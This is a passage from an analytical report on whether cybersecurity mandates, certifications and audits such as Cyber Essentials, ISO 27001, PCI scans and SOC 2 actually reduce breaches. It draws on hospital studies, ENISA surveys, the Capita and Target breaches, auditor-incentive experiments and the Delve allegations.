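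The study therefore suggests that how a hospital adopts technology matters, but it is poor evidence of how much. Angst and colleagues also cite a working paper by Daniel Levin, who found that US hospitals facing active inspection were more likely to adopt quality-management programmes substantively. Quality management differs from security, but the finding suggests that close inspection can discourage adoption for show.

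### Voluntary and mandated spending

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, asked why hospitals spent money on security, which is closer to the question about mandates. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, they studied 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. They classed spending as proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came after. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the failure rate.

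In one version of their analysis, which measures spending in money, Kwon and Johnson found that each extra unit of proactive spending went with a failure rate about 4% lower where no legal requirement applied, but less than 1% lower where one did. Reactive spending made no detectable difference in either case. They conclude that security spending is more effective when it is voluntary, although the law's estimated effect on the return from spending is only borderline significant. The Temple summary suggests this is because an organisation under a mandate might be trying to meet the requirement when it should be analysing the threats it faces.

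In the same analysis, the estimated failure rate among organisations with no security spending was almost 80% lower where a legal requirement applied. However, each extra dollar of spending was associated with a smaller reduction in failures under the requirement. Box-ticking could explain this, but so could diminishing returns. If the law had already pushed hospitals into the most useful precautions, further spending would have fewer failures left to prevent.

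*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* found proactive security spending more cost-effective than spending after a breach. Johnson calls it a "win-win" because it lowers hospitals' security costs while protecting patients better. But the invented power company is tempted to spend as little as the rule allows, and the study's comparison doesn't show that self-interest would lead it to run the real programme instead.

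There is also some evidence from outside hospitals. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, concluded that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless security awareness also increases.

### From firewalls to AI defences

Of the technologies in the hospital studies, intrusion detection is the most similar to today's AI defences. Anomaly detection that only raises alerts blocks nothing unless somebody investigates them, whereas a firewall blocks some attacks even if nobody looks at it for a year. An operator that installs anomaly detection for show therefore probably loses more of the benefit than a hospital that neglects its firewall.

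Triage agents complicate this argument because they do part of the investigation themselves. A good one could give an understaffed operator real protection. But someone has to check that it closes the right alerts, and the common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested often closed the wrong ones.

Angst and colleagues also found that substantive adopters' breach rate rose from 2005 to 2006 before levelling off, and they infer that security technology takes at least a year to become effective while staff learn to use it. The evidence is thin because 2005 was the first year of public breach records and only nine hospitals appear in them. A similar delay is still plausible for AI defences, which often need a learning period and considerable adjustment to reduce false alarms. An operator that installs one a month before an audit will be able to show it to the auditor well before it provides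 much protection.

The size of the effects in the hospital studies shouldn't carry over at all, because those studies covered data breaches, including accidental ones by staff, and an attack that stops a water pump is a different kind of event. The attackers in those studies also didn't have the AI models now available. Angst and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. The motive for symbolic adoption seems more general, because power companies and hospitals both answer to outsiders who can see what they bought more easily than how they use it.

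### What mandates still achieve

A rule can be worth having even if every operator does the minimum to comply. Suppose the cheap product in the example cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 9%. The company would spend €1 million to save €0.4 million, so it would never buy the product voluntarily, but everyone together would gain €2 million. Minimal compliance only has to do some good, and the weakest operators are the most likely to benefit because they would otherwise have done nothing.

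Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, found that among 243 hospitals, compliance significantly improved actual security where security operations were immature but made no difference where they were mature. The sample is small and compliance is measured by each hospital's own perception, but the finding makes sense, since a hospital that already patches promptly and trains its staff learns little from a checklist.

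A later study by the same researchers, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), has a stronger design. US hospitals could attest that they had met federal standards for the "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting the data. The study matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how their breaches changed over time. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, and attestation showed no link to malicious breaches by insiders. A mandate of this kind seems to improve security once rather than steadily.

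The most relevant recent evidence is a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of 1,080 professionals at organisations in sectors that the NIS 2 Directive treats as highly critical (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025, *NIS Investments 2025*). Regulatory compliance was the most common driver of security investment, named by 70%, compared with 42% for customers' requirements. The 70% figure isn't comparable with the share in Bridewell's UK survey, which was half as large, because ENISA's respondents could name several drivers.

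Respondents also reported benefits beyond compliance: 41% cited better identification and reduction of risks, 35% faster detection of incidents, and 26% better response and recovery. Only 4% saw no measurable improvement. These answers may be too favourable, because they come from people whose organisations had just spent the money, and managers rarely report that a budget was wasted. Even so, about two-thirds didn't name faster detection, the main benefit an AI defence is supposed to bring.

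It is harder to tell whether the directive raised spending. In ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024), security accounted for 9% of IT investment, 1.9 percentage points more than in 2022. The share was still 9% in the following year's survey, so the increase came before the October 2024 deadline for national laws. Operators may have been preparing for NIS 2, and most expected to raise their budgets for it, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. But fear of attacks would have produced the same rise.

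In the 2024 survey, sectors that NIS 2 brought under EU security rules for the first time were already spending about as much as sectors that the earlier directive had covered for years. The comparison is rough, but if rules strongly raised spending, the older group should have been well ahead, unless the newly covered sectors had already spent heavily in anticipation of the rules.

In ENISA's 2024 survey, 89% of organisations expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS 2. A year later, most teams were about the same size, and security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share ENISA has recorded. Philippou and colleagues found that budgets were going to technology and outside services. Operators may have had little choice, since 45% of respondents said they struggled to find candidates with the right skills. But even a well-intentioned operator may end up with symbolic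 adoption if it buys tools and can't hire people to run them.

Basic security work also remained slow. About 60% of organisations took more than a month to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 28% took more than three months. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56% took more than a month, so there is no sign of improvement, though the samples differ. Half of the organisations named patching among the hardest NIS 2 requirements, and 30% hadn't tested or assessed their security in the past year.

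Banking is the main encouraging case. Compliance is no longer clearly the main reason banks invest, which Philippou and colleagues take as an early sign that banks have absorbed the rules into everyday practice. Banking was also the only sector that felt adequately prepared for attacks through suppliers. Banks have had demanding supervisors for years, but they also have more money than most water companies, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

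Small and medium-sized operators have the most to gain from a minimum standard. Among them, 63% had not assessed their security in the past year, 51% took more than three months to apply critical patches, and 94% had trouble attracting security staff. A mandate that got them to patch and test would probably do a lot of good. An AI defence suits them much less, because it requires the security staff they struggle to hire.

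Many operators will pay an outside firm to run their security, which may only move the problem to that firm. In the same survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems, and 43% had not tested their own security in the past year. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts the patching figure with the EU's good overall results. A small water company that hires such a provider may satisfy its auditor but become vulnerable through the provider's unpatched systems.

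## Breaches at certified organisations

A small water company can't easily check how quickly its outside IT provider installs patches, so it may ask for a security certificate instead. Auditors and regulators rely on certificates for the same reason. If certified organisations suffer far fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones, an operator that buys protection to satisfy an auditor may still be safer. Otherwise, a certificate is weak evidence that the water company's provider is secure.

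### Three breaches

Target, an American retailer, told investors that in autumn 2013 an independent assessor had found the part of its network that handled payment cards compliant with the card industry's security standard. That November, attackers used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter a different part of the network, then reached the tills and copied about 40 million card numbers. A malware detection product raised alerts, but Target's staff reviewed them and decided they didn't need immediate action.

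Capita, a British outsourcing company that runs the administration of more than 600 pension schemes, lost data on about 6.7 million people in March 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million for the breach. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) explains the fines and traces the attack almost hour by hour.

At 07:52 on 22 March, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, probably from a website that installed it without the employee's knowledge. Within ten minutes, Capita's endpoint detection product sent the security team an alert in plain English, rated "high", the second most serious of four levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but its staff took 58 hours to isolate the computer. About four and a half hours after the download, the attackers were already using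 an administrator account that controlled a whole section of the network. They copied nearly a terabyte of data and launched ransomware on 31 March.

Capita told the ICO that its detection product had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO could not reconcile this with Capita's earlier answers, and found that the process had in any case run long enough to install two attack tools. Disconnecting the computer from the network required a person to act.

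The delay was part of a pattern. In every month from November 2022 to March 2023, Capita met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-rated alerts. It also sold the same security team's services to other companies, which the ICO counted against it when setting the fine.

An auditor who asked whether Capita had threat detection would have correctly recorded that it did. But staff were already failing to clear the queue of alerts, and a more advanced detector would only have added to it. A good AI agent for sorting the queue might have helped. So might a simple rule, with no AI, that isolates any computer on which the product reports an attempt to steal passwords. The rule would sometimes cut off an employee who had done nothing wrong.

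Capita also knew about the weakness that probably let the attackers spread. When an administrator logs on to a Windows computer, the computer keeps a scrambled copy of the password in memory. An intruder who controls that computer can steal the copy and use it to log on elsewhere as the administrator. The usual remedy is to let the most powerful accounts log on only to the few servers that run the network, but Capita had no such restriction. Penetration testers had reported the problem in August 2022, and again in January and February 2023. Capita fixed one of the two findings on the day the attackers got in, but the other was still open. Capita couldn't confirm how the attackers took over the account, but the ICO judged that they had most likely used a stolen password copy.

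Capita ran 139 penetration tests in the year before the attack, but it had apparently never tested the business units that lost data, because they didn't meet its criteria for testing. The ICO found no evidence of an internal security audit of those units either. Capita had begun to retire its own audit process at the end of 2022, and its board approved the replacement in February 2023, so the attack came during the changeover.

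In its list of relevant standards, the ICO's October 2025 notice says that Capita "is an accredited organisation" under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That present-tense wording doesn't establish what certification Capita held in March 2023, or whether it covered the pensions business.

Capita's entries in a government purchasing catalogue list different certificates for different services. For a document management service, Capita lists a certificate from BSI, the British standards body, covering IT infrastructure work in UK data centres. Elsewhere in the same entry, it refers to a certified system "across all our operational sites". For a service that tests and advises clients, it lists a certificate from SGS dated August 2023, and for an education product, one from the British Assessment Bureau dated April 2024. A customer who read only that Capita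 was certified would not know which of these applied. None of the three entries covers the pensions business, so they can't show whether it had a certificate of its own.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, was attacked in February 2024. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they launched ransomware, and pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to get paid. The company was subject to the HIPAA Security Rule, which is a legal mandate rather than a certification and did not name multi-factor authentication.

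### Why cases can't settle the question

These breaches show that certification doesn't make a company immune, but they don't show whether it lowers the risk. Measuring that would require knowing how many certified companies attackers failed to get into, and how similar uncertified companies fared over the same period. Journalists and regulators write about breaches, so companies that avoided them are largely missing from the public record.

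Some certificates cover only part of a company. If attackers enter through an uncertified unit, researchers must decide whether to count the breach as one at a certified organisation, and their choice could change a study's result.

Even a full count of breaches can mislead, because companies don't get certified at random. Certified firms may be larger, hold more data worth stealing and attract more attacks. Suppose that 6% of certified firms suffer a breach in a year, compared with 5% of other firms, but that 12% of the certified firms would have suffered one without the certificate. Certification would then have halved their risk, even though comparing the two groups makes it look useless or slightly harmful.

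Breach comparisons can also make certification look more effective than it is. Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, and they would have had few breaches anyway. The table shows both possibilities with invented figures.

| | Uncertified firms | Certified firms | Certified firms, had they not been certified | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms attract more attacks | 5% | 6% | 12% | One-fifth more breaches | Risk halved |
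| Certified firms were already careful | 5% | 2% | 2% | 60% fewer breaches | None |

The first two columns of figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the certificate. Working that out requires the third column, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to estimate it, for example by matching each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and breach history.

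There is some reason to expect both distortions. A breach can prompt a firm to get certified. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) cites earlier research in which breached firms were significantly more likely to invest in security the following year. The certified group would then contain unusually many firms with known weaknesses. This may also be why the American hospitals that bought more security technology reported more breaches. In the other direction, managers who worry about security are presumably more likely both to seek a certificate and to install patches promptly.

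### Cyber Essentials

The best available figures are for Cyber Essentials, a certificate the UK government launched in 2014. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration (for example, changing default passwords), control over who can access what, malware protection, and patching. At the basic level, a firm answers questions about itself and an outside body checks the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the firm's systems. Firms must renew either certificate every year.

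The scheme is meant to protect against common internet attacks that need little skill. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) refers other organisations to the scheme for help with their security.

Insurers' records suggest that certification has a very large benefit. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry commissioned from a research firm, repeats a National Cyber Security Centre estimate, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In a speech on the day the evaluation came out, which the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the figure at 92% and concluded that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

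Comparing holders of the same policy is a strength because it removes differences in what the insurance covers, but it doesn't remove differences between the firms. The evaluation's summary also doesn't give the number of policies or claims behind the 80%, which matters because claims are rare. If there were equal numbers of certified and uncertified firms, and 25 uncertified firms had claimed, the reduction would be 80% with five claims from certified firms and 92% with two. A difference of three claims could therefore explain the gap between the two headline figures.

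The insurance itself may account for part of the gap. Some firms receive cover with their certificate at no extra cost, while firms without a certificate have to buy it. A firm that bought cover probably expects to need it and knows it has it, but one that got it with a certificate may forget about it and deal with a small incident itself. If the comparison included such packages, certified firms would make fewer claims even if they had just as many incidents.

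In DSIT's survey of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the five controls in place anyway. If they are right, the certificate changed little, and much of the gap in claims comes from the kind of firm that applies. The researchers suspect overconfidence, with some justification. Organisations that had never been certified were about as sure of their understanding of security as holders were, and some holders said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

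But not every holder applied out of caution. Since 2014, suppliers bidding for certain public contracts have had to hold the certificate or show equivalent controls, according to the UK government's procurement notice *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025). In DSIT's survey, 35% of holders gave this as their main reason for first getting certified. These firms are probably more like their uncertified competitors than firms that volunteered are, though a firm that can win government work is likely to be better organised than average.

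Selection could explain the whole gap only if certificate holders had been a fifth as likely to claim as other organisations before they applied. If they had been half as likely, the certificate would still have cut their claims by 60%, from a half to a fifth of the other organisations' rate. Cyber Essentials therefore probably reduces claims, perhaps by a good deal, but the data don't justify the word "prove" or either of the exact figures.

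DSIT also cites a 2015 laboratory evaluation in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls work when firms apply them properly, but the evaluation didn't measure how many certified firms do. Firms can also be breached without any software flaw, for example when a caller persuades an employee to reveal a password.

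National statistics can't show much about whether the scheme works. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the government's praise for the scheme with record numbers of cyberattacks in the UK. But in February 2024 just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate. Even if certification had prevented every attack on them, the national total would barely have changed.

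### ISO 27001

Cyber Essentials is a check that particular controls are in place, while ISO 27001 is mainly about management. Under ISO 27001, an organisation identifies its risks, decides how to treat each one, trains its staff, keeps records and reviews the results. The standard lists controls ranging from physical entry to supplier agreements (114 in the 2013 edition), but the organisation selects from them according to its own risk assessment. It also chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover. Two certified companies can therefore protect themselves in very different ways.

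ISO 27001 therefore suits a large operator better than five fixed controls do, but it is harder to link it to fewer breaches. One supporter, PECB, which sells ISO 27001 training and certification, has tried to show a link. It reviewed companies that had suffered large breaches in 2014 and 2015 and reported that none had held a certificate at the time.

PECB's finding that none of the breached companies were certified is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. By PECB's own figures, about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014, a tiny share of all companies. Large companies are more likely to have one, so suppose that 5% of the companies at risk of a headline breach were certified and that the review covered 20 breaches. Even if the certificate made no difference, the chance that all 20 companies would be uncertified is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

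PECB also reports that some of the breached companies had implemented the standard's requirements without being certified. If anything, this counts against the standard, since these companies had done much of the work and still suffered large breaches. PECB responds that nobody can tell how well a company has complied until an outsider certifies it.

The claim that breached companies weren't really following the standard can't be tested if every breach is taken as proof of it. After a breach, an investigator can nearly always find something the company failed to do, as the ICO did when it measured Capita against ISO 27001's guidance on fixing known vulnerabilities and responding to alerts. A fair test would go by the certificate a company held before the attack, regardless of what investigators found later.

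More recent academic work hasn't closed the gap. In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014 to 2015 and from 2019 to 2024. The thesis identifies access control, the security of day-to-day operations, and supplier relations as the areas of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. This is plausible, since Target's attackers came in through a supplier, and both Capita and Change Healthcare had weak access controls. However, a sample made up only of breaches can show how they happened, but not how often certified companies avoid them.

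Malliouris and Simpson studied share prices instead. They estimated how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market around the day it received a certificate, then compared this with how the shares actually moved. The shares of companies in their sample rose after 145 Cyber Essentials awards and fell after 76 ISO 27001 awards, and both movements were statistically significant. An earlier study they cite, of 111 American announcements, found a rise of 0.72% over two days for ISO 27001.

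Share-price reactions don't measure security, because investors can't see inside a company's network. The rise after Cyber Essentials awards may simply reflect access to government contracts. Malliouris and Simpson suggest several reasons why investors might dislike news of a security investment, including the cost of keeping a certificate and the suspicion that the company is reacting to an undisclosed breach. An ISO 27001 certificate could prevent breaches and still lower the share price if investors think it costs more than it saves.

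DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 55%, and the answers are self-reported. Still, some organisations with an internationally recognised security certificate admit that they lack a basic control such as prompt patching or a proper firewall. ISO 27001 allows this if the organisation has considered the risk and accepted it, but a customer who sees the certificate is unlikely to know that a control is missing.

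### Which controls go with fewer breaches

The evidence is much better for the five Cyber Essentials controls than for general management certificates, but it covers the five only as a package. The insurance figures can't show whether patching, firewalls or control over administrator accounts contributes most. The three breaches suggest that access control deserves particular attention, because the attackers used other people's login details in each case. However, three famous cases are a weak basis for ranking controls.

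An operator also can't learn much about AI defences from these figures. Malware protection is the only one of the five controls that an AI product would obviously provide, and a conventional product can satisfy it. The claims data therefore support spending on basic measures first, as Crisanto and colleagues advised banks to do, but they can't show whether an AI defence would add anything once those measures are in place. Cyber Essentials concerns ordinary internet-facing computers, so its requirement to patch quickly doesn't apply to plant controllers.

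Hardly anything is known about how ISO 27001 certification affects breaches. It may reduce them considerably, since a company that regularly reviews its risks ought to find some of them, and the lack of good studies does not show that it has no effect. But a regulator who accepts the certificate as proof that an operator is secure is relying on the plausibility of that reasoning and the quality of the auditors.

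Insurers could produce better evidence fairly easily, because they already hold most of the data. They know which clients claimed, how large those clients are, and often which certificates and controls they reported when they applied for cover. An insurer could compare firms that have the basic Cyber Essentials certificate with similar firms that have Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires the same controls but has assessors test them. If the Plus firms made far fewer claims, that would suggest that many of the others had overstated their security. The insurer could also take firms that got certified only because a contract required it, measure how their claims changed after certification, and compare that with the change at similar firms that don't sell to the government. For ISO 27001, it would need to record the scope of each certificate and whether each breach began inside that scope.

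## How much security audits detect

A firm that fills in a form about its own security can unintentionally overstate it, and an assessor who tests the firm's systems should catch some of that. How much depends on which systems the assessor tests, how many examples they check, how good the test is and what they do about a failure.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose 4,000 employees leave a large hospital group each year. Its policy is to close each leaver's computer account within one working day, so that neither the leaver nor anyone who has stolen the leaver's password can still log in. An auditor wants to know whether the hospitals follow this policy.

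The auditor and the hospital group first agree on the scope, meaning the sites, systems and months the audit covers. The group knows its own network far better than the auditor does and usually proposes the scope, so a clinic it bought last spring may be left out. Similarly, Capita's penetration tests apparently didn't cover the units that lost its pension data.

The auditor then requests evidence, such as the written policy, the personnel department's list of leavers and the system's record of closed accounts. The organisation under audit supplies nearly all of it. If agency nurses aren't on the personnel list, the auditor can't pick one to check.

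Checking 4,000 accounts by hand would take weeks, so the auditor draws a sample of perhaps 25 names and tests each one. A lenient auditor accepts a ticket an administrator has marked as done. A stricter one compares the date the employee left with the date the system disabled the account, or checks the live system to see whether the account still works.

Finally, the auditor writes a report that lists the failures and judges whether they are serious. For American suppliers of computing services, the usual report is SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months.

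### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose the hospitals fail to close 5% of accounts on time, which is 200 a year. An audit of 25 randomly chosen accounts would have a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no failures. With a sample of 60, that chance falls to 0.95^60, or about 5%.

| How often the control fails | Chance that a sample of 25 misses every failure | Chance that a sample of 60 misses every failure |
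|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Almost zero |

An auditor who checks 60 names and finds no failures can be fairly confident that the hospitals leave fewer than one account in 20 open. To be as confident that the figure is below one in 100, the auditor would need to check 299 names and find no failures. Even then, up to 40 accounts a year might stay open, and an intruder may need only one of them to get in.

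These figures are a best case, because they assume a complete list, a random sample and a test that recognises every failure. If the test recognises only half of the failures, a sample of 60 misses all of them 22% of the time instead of 5%. If the hospital picks the names, sample size hardly matters.

Sampling is much better at detecting gross neglect. Capita answered fewer than 30% of its high-rated alerts on time, so an auditor who picked three of those alerts at random would have had a better than 97% chance of finding at least one answered late. But the auditor would have had to check response times, not just whether Capita had a detection product.

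### Planted flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, planted flaws and counted how many a real test detected. The card industry requires every shop that takes cards to meet its security standard. Only some of the shops with more than about a million card transactions a year face an on-site audit. The rest rely on a questionnaire and a quarterly scan, in which an outside firm's software probes the shop's systems over the internet.

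The researchers built a working online shop from open-source software and gave it 35 security flaws. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping card security codes in the database, which an outside scan cannot detect. Scanning software could in principle find the other 29, and the card industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six firms, four of them on the industry's approved list. They fixed only what each firm required, then ordered another scan to obtain the certificate.

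The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. All six firms certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Seven remained in the version the best scanner passed, and 18 in the version two of the other approved firms passed. None of the six noticed that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two login pages where an attacker could enter database commands, and the best scanner wrongly reported such a flaw in the currency menu.

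The firms also let through flaws they had found. All six discovered that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which is an automatic fail under the industry's guidance. Four recorded it as minor and didn't require a fix.

Price did not indicate quality. One approved firm charged $2,995 a year and another charged $495, and their results were identical because the cheaper firm used the expensive firm's scanning system. Rahaman and colleagues withheld the firms' names because some firms forbid customers to publish test results, so a shop owner who reads the study still can't tell which scanner to buy.

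The researchers then ran a gentler tool of their own on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks demand it, but couldn't confirm this. The 86% figure overstates the danger, because the most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was loading program code from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. An attacker would have to tamper with that code first to exploit the flaw. Cruder faults were rarer. About 14% of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, 5% had a database open to the internet, and none used the default database password.

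The scanning firms may have improved since 2019. On-site auditors, whom Rahaman and colleagues didn't study, ought to find more because they can interview staff and read settings that scanners can't access. But nobody seems to have tested them the same way, by planting flaws in a company and counting how many they report.

### Gaps in the standards

Even an audit that missed nothing would show only that the operator had followed the standard. For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers read three American standards line by line, looking for places where an organisation that complied fully would still be exposed. The standards protect tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid.

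*Compliance Cautions* lists 148 issues of varying severity in security standards. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own organisations, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and did not support the remaining three. They did not assess the other 99, and some of the 36 may be minor. Still, the experts agreed that organisations commonly use the standards as literal checklists, and the standards leave gaps when used that way.

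Audits can miss mundane gaps in security. If a rule requires staff to review security logs every two weeks, a company that does so on schedule passes its audit, but an intruder who needs half an hour to get from one computer to the next will have finished long before anybody looks.

The researchers also found no clearly defined way to report a weakness in a standard, so an auditor who notices one may have nobody to tell. Some organisations deal with the gaps themselves. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examines the measures that organisations in fields such as electricity and health care add to their mandatory requirements. An operator that adds such measures gets the same certificate as one that meets only the minimum.

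### Who wants a certificate

A certificate is worth less if the organisations with the most to hide are the most eager to get one, a problem economists call adverse selection. A dubious online shop may gain much more from a seal of approval on its website than a well-known shop does, so a certifier that checks very little will attract dubious shops.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman looked for this effect among more than 500,000 popular websites, some of which had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals at the time. Edelman measured trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for threats to visitors. According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman compared only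 complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman judged it more favourably.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants never earned its seal and that every certified site had to change something first. These figures are not evidence that the seal was reliable. If the 12% were all untrustworthy sites, then about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among uncertified sites, which would be severe adverse selection. If the 12% were mostly honest sites with poor paperwork, the screening was rejecting the wrong applicants.

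TRUSTe has a better defence, because its seal was about privacy while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. A site could keep its privacy promises and still offer harmful downloads, but few visitors who saw a trust seal would have made that distinction. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

Adverse selection should be weaker among power companies because audits are mandatory for them. It could return through the choice of auditor, since operators with the most to hide have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor, and auditors know that clients can go elsewhere.

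### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could neither pick the auditor nor withhold the money. They also sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their readings were. The remaining plants carried on as before and served as the comparison group.

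Under the usual arrangement, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions independently of the auditors and found that plants polluted less. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, mostly because the heaviest polluters cut theirs. Since the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, the result doesn't show which had the most effect.

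The conflict of interest is much the same in cybersecurity. Suppliers who need a SOC 2 report choose and pay the accountant, just as employers choose and pay the auditor under New York City's rules on hiring algorithms. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in security, so nobody knows whether security auditors skew their findings as much as Gujarat's auditors did. They do have more room to be generous, because so much of a security audit is a matter of judgement.

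Re-checking is harder to apply to security audits than to emissions tests. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. No instrument measures the security of a hospital network. A year without a breach may mean strong defences or a lack of interest from attackers. Two honest testers may find different flaws, and a flaw that only the second finds may come from a change to the network after the first test.

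An inspector can still re-measure parts of security almost as easily as smoke. Records show how many former employees' accounts are open, how long a critical patch waited, and how quickly staff answered last month's alerts, so an auditor who misreported them would run a real risk of exposure. But operators would soon learn which numbers the inspectors check, and might neglect everything else. The plants in Gujarat also had a regulator to fear, whereas a company whose certificate is voluntary can replace a strict auditor.

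### Doubts about the reports themselves

Sometimes there is no real auditor. SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary from the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a technology company's chief executive who sought a $10.7 million contract with the commission by falsely claiming that a data centre had the highest rating. The claim relied on an entity that the executive had created. A grand jury indicted the executive in 2024. If a financial regulator can be deceived this way, a small water company probably can be too.

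It has been much harder to establish what happened at Delve, an American start-up whose software gathers evidence for SOC 2 and similar reports. In early 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used foreign certification mills behind American-looking auditors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client. The accusations also included draft reports with conclusions written before the client had submitted any evidence, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, which stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

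Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It describes its pre-filled board minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and finalise. It also argues that reports resemble one another when clients adopt the same standard set of controls. According to The Tech, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

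The facts that reporters have confirmed are less dramatic. Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. By early April, Delve was dropping audit firms it considered substandard and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve had first described the audit firms in its network as established and independent, so it had at least vouched for some that it later considered inadequate. This is far from proof that anyone fabricated evidence.

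Two of Delve's customers, LiteLLM and Context AI, also had security incidents. Attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM's software, and TechInformed reports that LiteLLM then said it would get new certificates. Context AI's incident led to a data breach at the web-hosting company Vercel, and TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's certification. These incidents are poor evidence about the quality of Delve's work. Delve claims more than 1,700 customers, and if one company in 100 has a publicised incident each year, about 17 of them would have one regardless of who prepared their reports.

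The accountants' own checks were badly suited to finding the alleged problem. Accounting firms in the review programme of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, have another firm examine their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file can't see whether 50 other clients received the same report under a different name. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that one file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may now need to compare several reports, often about five, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

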